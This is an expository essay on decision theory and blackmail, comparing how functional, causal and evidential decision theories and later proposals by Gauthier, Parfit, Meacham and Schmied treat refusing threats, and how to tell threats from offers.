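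Schwarz thinks the difficulty could be fatal. Mathematicians do reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive an absurdity to show that there isn't one. But by the usual rules, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the Countess's procedure in fact outputs "pay", she could prove that if it had output "refuse", the Baron would have left her alone, and also that he would have threatened her. She needs rules that allow the first conclusion and block the second, and no accepted theory provides them.

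Her probabilities would also be incoherent. While supposing the false output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies a different output. She is then certain of some premises and certain that one of their consequences is false, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximization from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires probabilities to remain coherent under a supposition.

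It is also unclear how much else would change if FDT gave a different output. In an example Schwarz calls Procreation, an FDT agent is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children, whereas a CDT agent in his place has none and has a better life. A reader objected in 2022 that the father can't have faced the same choice, because the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that the son had reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and he asked to see FDT properly applied to the case.

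The Countess has a similar problem. If she supposes that FDT outputs "refuse", she may also have to suppose that every FDT agent the Baron ever threatened refused him. He might then have given up blackmail years ago.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason about open questions, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, even though one of the possible answers must be contradictory. An FDT agent only needs to work out how a forecast would have differed, which people do fairly well without a theory. This is a reasonable ground for optimism, but an agent who has worked out her own output knows which answer is false, unlike a mathematician working on an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares say they hope to define probabilities conditional on mathematical statements, but they have no definition that works for false ones. Their formal version of FDT therefore takes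 the graph of dependences as given.

They also argue that CDT agents are no better off. In a deterministic world, Carl will take only one action, so he too has to imagine something that can't happen. Schwarz disagrees. When he considers taking the other option, he imagines that his decision procedure chose it, and he sees nothing impossible about that. His distinction seems right, since a slightly different Carl could refuse without getting any arithmetic wrong. But if the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, this other Carl refuses a threat that she would never have sent him, which conflicts with what the real Carl believes about her.

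Schwarz also asks why FDT's supporters don't use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different procedure. They reject it because the agent would still have to work out how every predictor would have responded. This doesn't look very hard for the Countess, because a Baron who had studied her would have noticed if she had been a different kind of person. She can reach FDT's conclusion without supposing anything mathematically impossible. The idea is less helpful for the three pilots, who have to consider one another's reasoning as well as their own. Schwarz could still object that it is too late for the Countess to choose what kind of person the Baron studied.

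Schwarz's remaining objection is to how an FDT agent values refusing. If the Baron is a perfect predictor and foresees that the Countess would refuse, he doesn't threaten her, so she never refuses. FDT then assigns refusing a value of 0, which is the value of a world in which she doesn't refuse. But whatever would happen if she refused must include her refusing, so 0 can't be the value of what would happen if she refused. Schwarz recommends that FDT's supporters stop making claims about the act and say instead that they are evaluating the supposition that FDT outputs it.

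Yudkowsky and Soares can easily accept this, because they already prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies. It is reasonable to value a policy for what happens when nobody has to carry it out, just as a guard dog may be worth most to an owner whose house no burglar ever enters. This explains why the Countess should want the Baron to expect a refusal, but she needs a further argument for refusing if he threatens her by mistake.

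Even someone who accepts FDT has to know what depends on her decision procedure. Suppose the Baron has never forecast anything and threatens people with red hair, who for some unrelated reason are more likely to pay. His records could look like a predictor's, with most threats going to payers, but a red-haired Countess would gain nothing from a policy of refusing. One test is whether a binding commitment to refuse, made before he chose whom to threaten, would have changed his mind. It would have deterred a Baron who studies people's reasoning but not one who goes by their hair. This test can fail in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher studies the agent's old code, because a new commitment may not change the prediction even though the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependences from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest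 open problem for FDT.

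## Whether it is rational to carry out a refusal that hurts

Almost everyone, including supporters of CDT, agrees that the Countess should have bound herself to refuse while she could, if doing so would have deterred the Baron. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls the same advice uncontroversial for someone who knows she will face Newcomb's problem and can bind herself before the prediction.

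But suppose she never bound herself. She may have resolved to refuse any blackmailer, or she may never have thought about it. The Baron has misjudged her and sent his threat, and she can still save herself 90 by paying. People who agree about the binding commitment disagree about whether refusing now would be rational.

### The case for paying

The case for paying is clearest in Schwarz's example of a victim who can escape ruin by giving a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer occasionally makes mistakes, so she may threaten even someone firmly disposed to refuse. The victim will never face such a demand again, so refusing would ruin him without deterring later threats or undoing the demand he has already received.

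Even if the blackmailer's mistakes are rare enough to make refusing the better policy, a victim who receives a demand still has to choose between paying a dollar and being ruined. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his judgement to Yudkowsky and Soares from neutral premises, and that they can't prove theirs to him.

MacAskill proposes a general principle that would support Schwarz. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he calls it Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain what situation she is in, and what each option would bring her, should choose the option with the highest utility. Probabilities have no role, because she isn't uncertain about anything. If the Countess is sure that the Baron will do as he says, she is choosing between −10 and −100, so she should pay. (MacAskill adds that a similar principle could cover people who are only almost certain.)

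In his example, called Bomb, the last person left in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take, and planted the bomb only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and left a note explaining that the bomb is there because she was expected to take the right-hand box.

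CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent goes left and takes the bomb. She reasons that if her procedure output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and planted no bomb, and she would save $100. As a policy, going left is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But she can see the bomb, and there is nobody else for her choice to impress or deter.

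One commenter noticed that the Bomb story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If they saw an empty left-hand box, the real person can have a policy of taking the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when it isn't. A UDT follower who saw the bomb would then pay the $100 too. Bomb is a problem for UDT only if the predictor simulated what the person would do on seeing the bomb.

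Demski replied more generally that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under the whole arrangement. Since the story gives the predictor's error rate, the calculation should include the vast number of cases in which a person who takes the left-hand box finds it empty. MacAskill's principle leaves these cases out, so it is not a neutral premise. It states in general terms exactly what supporters of UDT deny.

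Guaranteed Payoffs can also lead to a bad outcome in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the driver has brought the hitchhiker to town, she is certain that paying him will only lose her $1,000, so by MacAskill's principle she should keep the money. A driver who can foresee this leaves her in the desert. MacAskill can say that she should have become someone who pays, even though paying is the wrong act. This is consistent, but it implies that a hitchhiker can die because she acts rightly from the moment she meets the driver.

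### Do refusers do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents end up with more utility. In blackmail cases, whether this is true depends on which agents one compares. Suppose there are a hundred Countesses who would pay, a hundred who would refuse, and a Baron with an accuracy of 0.95.

| Average utility | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Among all hundred | −9.5 | −5 |
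| Among those the Baron threatens | −10 | −100 |

The refusers do better overall because the Baron threatens only five of them. But among people who face the same choice, the payers do far better. Schwarz thinks both comparisons make sense. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its lifetime would care about the average for the whole group. But Schwarz thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He concedes that he can't prove this.

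Even the engineer can't be sure that refusing is best, because other people may reward or punish the disposition to refuse. Schwarz made this point about Newcomb's problem with a variant called Newcomb's Revenge. A player can again take only a closed box or also take an open one containing $1,000, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the player would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this variant. Those who would take only the closed box in the original get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. Similarly, the Countess might have a rich aunt who disinherits any niece who would refuse to pay a blackmailer.

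A reader answered that such demons are rare, whereas people judge each other's characters every day to decide whom to trust. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer, who needs to know which situations are common. Schwarz replied that everyday cases may be less like Newcomb's problem than they seem, because real people also care about their integrity, their reputation and each other.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz doubts that this helps. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box. Deciding which problems are fair seems to require settling the original dispute.

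Philosophers had argued about the same kind of evidence for decades, under the heading "Why ain'cha rich?" People who follow CDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and usually leave with only $1,000. Their standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, found this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT's defenders are consistent. A better reply, from Gibbard and Harper, is that followers of EDT have the same problem if both boxes are transparent. They also take both, and the predictor, expecting this, has usually left them only $1,000.

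A parent or an engineer who knows enough about the world can therefore use a group's average to choose which disposition to instil. Applying that average to the Countess's choice also requires the premise that the act belonging to the best disposition or plan is itself rational.

### Intending to do what will hurt

Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear strategy, showed how strange it would be to reject that premise. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considered a nation that can prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill innocent people and achieve nothing. He held that it could be right to form this intention but wrong to act on it. A good and rational leader who understood this might be unable to form the intention, and might then have reason to corrupt himself in order to form it. Kavka was mainly concerned with morality,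 but the Countess has the same difficulty with self-interest, because it was in her interest to intend to refuse but is now against her interest to do so.

Kavka's later toxin puzzle involves neither an enemy nor a threat. As Gauthier (1994) retells it in *Assure and Threaten*, a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in someone's account at midnight if he believes she sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting insincerity. By eight o'clock he has either paid or not, so drinking the toxin would gain her nothing. Kavka thought drinking it couldn't be rational. But if she knows she will have no reason to drink it, she may be unable to intend to, and then she doesn't get the million.

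Edward McClennen answered such problems in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) with resolute choice. A resolute person adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. Suppose one Countess foresees that she would give in, and pays a lawyer 5 to make her refusal irrevocable. A resolute Countess gets the same protection for free by deciding to refuse and sticking to it. McClennen took such savings as evidence that resoluteness is rational.

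Gauthier argues similarly about the toxin. If there were no easier way to get the million, it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch, with a tube ready to deliver the toxin in the morning, so deciding to drink it and sleeping comfortably must be better still. This is a persuasive argument for deciding in the evening to drink, but a critic can accept it and still say that in the morning, when the money is in the bank and nothing forces the person to drink, there is no reason to do so.

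Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys attempts to close this gap. Some philosophers argue that not reconsidering a plan can be rational. This may help someone who is tempted to skip a morning run, but the Countess can hardly avoid reconsidering when a letter threatens her with ruin. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and hold that acting on a beneficial one is rational. Gauthier's is the best-known theory of this kind.

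Schwarz denies that resolve can make it rational for the Countess to decide to refuse the Baron. He accepts that an ideally rational agent might bind herself to a plan, so a rational Countess might end up refusing. But he says that such an agent no longer makes a decision when the time comes and carries out the plan like an automaton.

### Gauthier and Parfit

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier argued that if it is rational to make a threat, given its chance of success and how much enforcing it would hurt the threatener, then it is rational to enforce it when it fails. For example, if there is only a 5% chance that the Countess will refuse, the Baron's threat is worth making, so he should ruin them both if she does. By the same reasoning, a Countess who had good grounds for resolving to refuse should carry out her resolution, so both could be rational throughout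 and still destroy each other.

Derek Parfit's (2001) *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* gives a counterexample set on a desert island, where two people can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone disposed to ignore threats, so he makes himself one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man to have become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore this threat. He called this rational irrationality.

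By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about isolated threats. He contrasted them with promises between farmers. A farmer whose crops ripen first promises to help his neighbour later if the neighbour helps him now. When it is time to keep his promise, he has already received the help, so even after doing his share he is better off than if he had promised nothing. But a threat only has to be enforced if it has failed, and enforcing it leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made it.

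Gauthier therefore proposed a narrower test, under which it is rational to carry out a commitment only if, at the time of acting, one expects to do better by carrying it out than if one had never made it. A Countess who resolved to refuse this one Baron fails the test, because she gets −100 if she refuses, whereas without the resolution she would have paid and got −10.

The narrower test also rules out some attractive gambles. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gains 5 by harvesting alone. If he and his neighbour agree to help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of gaining 8 and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of 6.4. If he is unlucky, he does worse by keeping his promise than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. His neighbour can foresee this and won't take the risk, so the farmer is left with 5. Similarly, refusing is the better policy for the Countess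 against a Baron with an accuracy of 0.95, but she can't sincerely intend to refuse if she knows she would pay after an unlucky threat.

Gauthier softened this result by allowing for general policies. Suppose a Countess's policy of refusing has already deterred ten other blackmailers, each of whom would have taken 10 from her. If she now refuses the Baron, she will have lost 100 in all. Without the policy, she would have paid all eleven and lost 110. She passes the test, so refusing is rational. Schwarz's victim almost certainly fails it, because his policy saves him only a dollar per blackmailer and would have to deter a vast number of them to make up for his ruin. Gauthier ruled out "apocalyptic" threats on this ground, arguing that a rational person can't sincerely threaten something that would lose her more than her whole policy could gain.

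An objection from Parfit still applies to the Countess with ten successes. He supposes that being a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. If the islander hands over the coconut, he will soon be free. He has gained more from his disposition than he will lose by acting on it now, since without it he would already be dead. Parfit asks why he should die merely because it once saved him. Likewise, the Countess keeps the 100 she has saved whether or not she pays the Baron. Parfit saw some appeal in honouring a commitment to people whose trust has benefited us, but very little in honouring a commitment to ignore threats.

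Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still in one's interests. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut. But Gauthier wanted to show that keeping promises is rational, and being trustworthy is mostly useful while people are making agreements. Someone who could secretly break a promise to her own advantage would do better to stop being trustworthy for a moment, so on this view it would not be rational for her to keep the promise.

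Another of Parfit's examples, adapted from Schelling, is less damaging to the case for refusing. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts wasn't, even though it resulted from a useful state of mind. Burning them was a side effect that did nothing to deter the robber. The Countess's refusal, by contrast, is the act the Baron tries to predict, so someone could agree with Parfit about the manuscripts and still defend her.

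Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to the way Gauthier first argued for his theory. Gauthier started from the standard view that an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He observed that it would be best for people to believe his theory, and concluded that his theory was true. But the two theories are incompatible, so if the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory is false. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs would be best by its standard. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that FDT must be correct because a CDT agent would choose to turn herself into an FDT agent, since her choice shows only that FDT would be useful to her.

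### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's conclusion also favours refusing, but his argument does not rely on a past resolution. He starts from a defence of CDT and EDT by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004). In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she gains by taking the one on offer. So she takes them all and ends up with −9.

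If Eve could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that her trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from her decision theory. One could defend CDT in the same way when its followers give in to blackmail. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that her success there doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. The excuse would work if no decision rule could have saved an Eve who couldn't bind herself, but he describes a rule that could.

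He calls it cohesive decision theory. An agent considers complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision problem she might face. She values each strategy *CS* by

$$\text{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

where *iu* is her initial utilities and $ic(w_i : CS)$ is the initial probability she gives to the world $w_i$ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. She then performs whatever act the best strategy specifies for her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. Unlike McClennen's and Gauthier's agents, she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan, so even a Countess who has never thought about blackmail can follow the rule.

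The rule is close to UDT, but its implications depend on whether the supposition is read evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, the Countess refuses if the Baron's forecasts are accurate enough. On the causal reading, she refuses only if her strategy could have influenced his forecast. Meacham notes that even a CDT agent who can bind herself takes both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Likewise, a Countess following the causal version would pay a Baron who had based his forecast on her ancestors' letters.

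Several people asked Meacham why an agent should be guided by her initial probabilities when she now has better ones. He replied that the question assumes it is reasonable to maximize expected utility by one's current probabilities, which he disputes. Like Demski in the case of the sandwiches, he added that a strategy can take new information into account. He said that cohesive decision theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. By that standard it does well with Eve and badly with Bomb, where it too can require a person to choose the burning box. Someone who finds Schwarz's verdict on the $1 demand obvious therefore has the same kind of evidence against the theory that Meacham offers for it.

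### Pride

Schwarz thinks we can explain the appeal of refusing without changing decision theory. Cases like blackmail may have been common in human evolution, so we might expect evolution to have favoured people who refuse. But it could have done this by changing what people want. For example, the Countess would refuse out of pride if submitting in itself lowered her utility by more than 90. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and make it care about what happens to others.

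Pride plausibly explains why real people defy blackmailers, but it gives a Countess who lacks it no reason to refuse. Pride is also less selective than a policy. A proud Countess would refuse even a Baron who chose his victims by tossing a coin, although her pride would not protect her from being chosen. And preferring ruin to losing a dollar would take a great deal of pride, which the victim in Schwarz's example does not have.

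### Keeping a general commitment

Elias Schmied makes another proposal in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 8 July 2026. Schmied suggests that supporters of FDT and UDT stop presenting refusal as a discovery about rational choice, and that people instead make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. On this view, someone who later refuses a blackmailer is being loyal to her past self. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover which choices fall under the general commitment.

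The proposal explains why a refuser might feel bound without supposing that she can change the past. It also covers threats she never foresaw, which a resolution about one Baron would not. Schmied describes a person in Bomb who desperately wants to take the safe box, finds that she can't betray her earlier self, and burns. He says it is an empirical question whether real people could keep a commitment under such pressure.

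He calls it tautological that everyone should make the commitment, but a Countess who already has the Baron's letter would do better if her commitment started with the next threat. Schmied thinks hardly anyone needs to worry about such cases, because predictors are unlikely to have studied people closely enough before those people made the commitment. That may be true in general, but the Countess is already in such a case.

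A reader of the LessWrong version complained that the proposal gives up the argument over what "rational" means, which he thought more important than making the advice palatable. Another commenter took the opposite view, arguing that the best decision procedure to adopt need not produce rational acts, just as a utilitarian might adopt a rule that sometimes has bad results. Schmied disagreed. He thinks the refusal itself is correct and that properly defending it requires metaphysics, so the new framing avoids the dispute without settling it.

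It is also unclear what reason the commitment gives the Countess to refuse once refusing will ruin her. If she values loyalty to her past self by more than 90, refusing is best for her under CDT, and loyalty works the same way as pride. If she doesn't value it that much but can't bring herself to pay, Parfit's comment on the threat-ignorer applies to her. He says that if a man finds he can't hand over the coconut, the strength of his disposition may excuse him from some criticism but can't make his act rational.

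## Telling a threat from an offer

A Countess who turned down every demand that came with an unpleasant alternative would soon go hungry, because grocers also keep back something she needs until she pays. She wants to refuse the Baron and still buy food, so her policy has to tell threats from offers. (A CDT agent who decides after the proposal has no such problem, since she pays in both cases.)

### Two proposals with the same payoffs

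Suppose a man has fixed a bomb to the Countess's car and will set it off unless she pays him 10. She would lose 100 if the car were destroyed, and he would lose 1 by setting off the bomb. On another day she is stranded and hungry, and another man offers to sell her food for a profit of 10. Going without would be 100 worse for her than eating for free, and he would lose 1 by throwing the food away. In both cases, she loses 10 and the man gains 10 if she pays, and she loses 100 and he loses 1 if she refuses. Nobody could tell from these numbers which man was the blackmailer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

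The threat and the offer differ in how the Countess would have fared without them. She already had a car when the bomber came along, but she had no food when she met the seller. The baseline is the outcome we compare a proposal with to judge whether it makes someone better or worse off. *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses a baseline to define extortion. The blackmailer must do best if the victim surrenders, and the victim must end up below the baseline both if she surrenders and if he carries out his threat. A buyer who threatens to walk away from a deal doesn't meet this definition, because walking away would leave the seller at the baseline.

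In his 2010 discussion of blackmail, Nesov asked why the baseline should matter once the bomber has made his demand and the Countess can no longer have the baseline outcome. But without a baseline, refraining from blowing up her car seems to count as a benefit to her.

Nesov suspected that blackmail isn't a feature of the decision problem. People may conclude, by mental processes they don't understand, that they shouldn't cooperate, and use "blackmail" as a name for how that conclusion feels. The rule "don't give in to blackmail" would then be little help, because the main difficulty is deciding what to call blackmail. He later tried to describe the structure of such cases by comparing them with counterfactual mugging.

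His readers and several philosophers have proposed baselines that might do better. Five cases help compare them: the car bomb, the sale of food, a passer-by who will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000, firefighters who threaten to strike, and a man who would blow up the Countess's car for fun but will spare it for a fee.

### If the other party had stayed away

The simplest baseline is what would have happened had the proposer never intervened. On this baseline, a proposal is a threat if the recipient is worse off than she would have been in that case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed something like this, and lecture notes on his work, *Coercion* (2026), call it the "subtraction baseline". Robert Nozick used a similar idea in 1974 to pick out what he called unproductive exchanges. Wysocki (2024) explains in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and the Libertarian Theory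 of Voluntariness* that someone who pays in such an exchange would have been better off if the other party had had nothing to do with him.

By this standard the car bomb is a threat and the sale of food is an offer. But the passer-by at the pond also counts as making an offer, since the child would have drowned if he hadn't been there. Frankfurt makes an exception for such cases, so that withholding a benefit counts as a threat if the recipient can't readily get it elsewhere, needs it badly, and faces an unfair price. The exception covers the pond case, but applying it requires already knowing what a fair price for a rescue would be.

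Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on what it is compared with. If the man who enjoys blowing up cars had never existed, the Countess's car would be safe, so by that comparison his proposal is a threat. But if he had existed and never spoken to her, he would have blown up the car, which makes his proposal an offer. The firefighters' proposal is also ambiguous. It is an offer compared with having no firefighters, since the city would burn, but a threat compared with their never having mentioned a strike, since they would be at work as usual.

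The philosopher Hillel Steiner chose the second reading. He compared the recipient's options with what would have happened without the proposal. If accepting and refusing are both worse than that, the proposal is a threat. If accepting is better and refusing changes nothing, it is an offer. If accepting is better but refusing is worse, it is a mixture he called a "throffer". *Coercive Offers* objects that this leaves out unattractive offers, which the recipient would rather refuse.

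Steiner's test is useful to the Countess when she faces the man who enjoys explosions, because refusing him wouldn't save her car. But a blackmailer can exploit the test by acting early. Suppose the bomber sets the bomb's timer on Monday and waits until Tuesday to ask for 10 to disarm it. The car would have exploded if he had kept quiet on Tuesday, so his proposal counts as an offer under Steiner's test.

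The philosopher David Zimmerman saw the same difficulty in employment. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an employer stops the people of an island from building boats and then offers a destitute islander work at a pittance. The job would make her better off, but Zimmerman still counts the offer as coercive, because the right comparison is with what she could have had if the employer hadn't interfered. In the bomb case, the right comparison is with the situation before Monday.

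### What normally happens and what ought to happen

Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969), which started the modern debate, compares a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. The two differ in Nozick's best-known example, in which a slave-owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the slave or own him.

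The baselines also differ in Nozick's example of a drug supplier, which Zimmerman (1981) discusses in *Coercive Wage Offers*. The supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now he also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. Compared with the usual sale, this is a threat. Compared with what the supplier morally should do, which we may suppose is not to supply the drug at all, it is an offer. Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten and the addict prefers his $20 dose, so both proposals are threats.

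Frankfurt objected that if the baseline is what a seller usually does, a shopkeeper threatens his customers whenever he raises his prices. Michael Gorr suggested letting the recipient's preferences decide every case, but that is a worse test. People would prefer free electricity, so by that test a company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them.

Using what usually happens as the baseline also gives an awkward result in the pond case. If people normally rescue strangers for nothing, the demand for $1,000 is a threat, but if they normally let strangers drown, it is an offer. A moral baseline avoids this result, but people often disagree about what others owe them. The firefighters may think the city owes them decent pay, while the city thinks they owe it protection from fire. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans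 took it for granted that there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey.

Even the Baron's threat is hard to classify on moral grounds. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, describes a busybody who demands $10,000 to keep quiet about a man's affairs. He could legally have told the man's wife, or asked the man for money without mentioning what he knew. Katz explains the ordinary distinction in terms of entitlement: a threat reduces what someone is entitled to, while an offer adds to it. If the Countess has no right to the Baron's silence, he seems to be offering to sell it to her.

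A moral baseline can also lead someone choosing a policy to refuse when refusing achieves nothing. The slave-owner's proposal is a threat by this standard, but he already beats the slave every day, so a slave who refuses the task gets the beating he would have had anyway. Similarly, the man who enjoys blowing up cars has no right to touch the Countess's car, but she will lose it if she refuses to pay him. Both men do serious wrong, but their victims gain nothing by treating the proposals as blackmail.

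### If the victim could not be moved

One of Nesov's readers suggested a baseline that leaves out morality. The Countess should ask what the other party would do if he thought she didn't respond to incentives. The bomber would then leave her car alone, since blowing it up would only make him worse off. The man who enjoys explosions would blow it up. The bomber's proposal is therefore a threat, and the other man's is an offer. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a similar baseline, which is what each party would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility.

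In the pond example, this makes the answer depend on the passer-by's character. His demand is blackmail if he is a decent man who would have jumped in anyway, but he is offering a service if he cares nothing for the child. The reader accepted both results.

Another reader objected that it is unclear how someone who doesn't respond to incentives would behave. She might act at random or, as Nesov pointed out, hand over $1,000 by default, which would give the passer-by every reason to ask for it. The suggestion works only if the other party expects her to refuse, and it is simpler to state that condition directly.

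### Which proposals to encourage

Other readers started from the Countess's wish that grocers would choose her and bombers would choose somebody else. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that successful bargaining encourages more trade, not more threats. People therefore work in advance to prevent extortion and make trade easier.

This is close to what the policy needs, but it also depends on an unstated baseline. A parent would want more passers-by who charge $1,000 to rescue a child if the pond would otherwise be deserted, and fewer if the alternative was people who rescue children for free. The Countess can't say whether she wants a kind of proposal until she knows what she would get instead.

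She can find out by comparing what happens if the other party expects her to refuse with what happens if he expects her to accept. As in the Baron's case, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities of a proposal under policies of accepting and refusing, so

$$V(\text{accept}) = q_1 U_{\text{accept}} + (1-q_1)\,U_{\text{none}}$$

$$V(\text{refuse}) = q_2 U_{\text{refuse}} + (1-q_2)\,U_{\text{none}}$$

where $U_{\text{none}}$ is her utility if he makes no proposal. With the bomber, $U_{\text{none}}$ is 0 because he leaves her car alone, and the formulas are the same as those for the Baron. With the food seller, $U_{\text{none}}$ is −100, which is also what she gets by refusing. A policy of refusing is then worth −100, and a policy of buying is worth −100 + 90*q*₁, so she should buy. The man who enjoys explosions also leaves her with −100 if they make no deal. The sums are the same as for the food,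 and she should pay him too.

Suppose that losing the child at the pond would be as bad for the parent as losing $10 million, and that the passer-by demands money from every parent who he thinks will pay. A policy of refusing is better than a policy of paying only if the chance that he would let the child of a parent who refuses drown is below one in ten thousand. The parent should therefore pay almost anyone who asks, even if the demand is disgraceful.

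| Case | Compared with the other party's absence | Compared with what people ought to do | If he expects a refusal | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb | Threat | Threat | He leaves the car alone | Refuse |
| Sale of food | Offer | Offer, unless he owes her food | He keeps the food | Buy |
| Drowning child | Offer | Threat | He may or may not help | Pay, unless he is almost certain to help |
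| Firefighters' strike | Offer | Disputed | They work, resign or strike | Depends on which they would do |
| Man who enjoys blowing up cars | Threat | Threat | He blows up the car | Pay |

If the firefighters would keep working without a raise, the city does better by refusing. If they would leave for better-paid jobs, they are offering their labour at a higher price. The union can reason about the city in the same way, and if each side wrongly expects the other to back down, there will be a strike.

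The comparison also answers Nesov's question. The outcome without a proposal matters because the Countess's policy can make it more or less likely, and it needs no other special status. His suspicion was partly right, since on this account calling something blackmail means that one does better with a policy of refusing it. But whether one does better depends on what the other party would do if he expected a refusal, and the Countess can look for evidence about that.

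### Hard bargaining

The same comparison can also favour refusing people who are only driving a hard bargain. Armstrong shows how easily blackmail and hard bargaining can turn into each other in a comic sequel to the story of the Countess and the Baron. He starts with a plausible definition of blackmail, in which the Baron does something that is bad for him in itself and makes sense only if it forces the Countess to benefit him, and she would prefer that he couldn't do it.

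The definition fits the Baron's first scheme against the Countess, in which an assistant will publish their letters unless she gives the Baron a valuable vase. The Countess then acquires the left sandal of a winged pair, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and hurries to buy it, planning to sell it to her at an inflated price. This also fits the definition, because he has no use for the sandal himself and she would rather have bought it from the shop.

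Armstrong changes a story about a man, a woman and a sandal step by step, asking each time whether it is still blackmail. In one step, the man already owns the shop and has told his staff to give its contents to charity, so he cancels the donation. When a puppy chews up the sandal, he gets the god Hephaestus to make another, which leaves the god too busy to make one for the woman. He then commits to accepting no less than 20 pieces of silver, having spent 19.98. Finally, he considers giving her the sandal as a present but decides against it. By then, the definition of blackmail seems to cover anyone who fails to give a present.

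Suppose the sandal is worth 100 to the Countess and the shop sells it for 20. If the Baron expects her to pay him 90 for it, he buys it first and she gains only 10. If he expects her to refuse, he leaves it in the shop, where she can buy it and gain 80. A policy of refusing protects her here, just as it does against his threat to reveal the affair.

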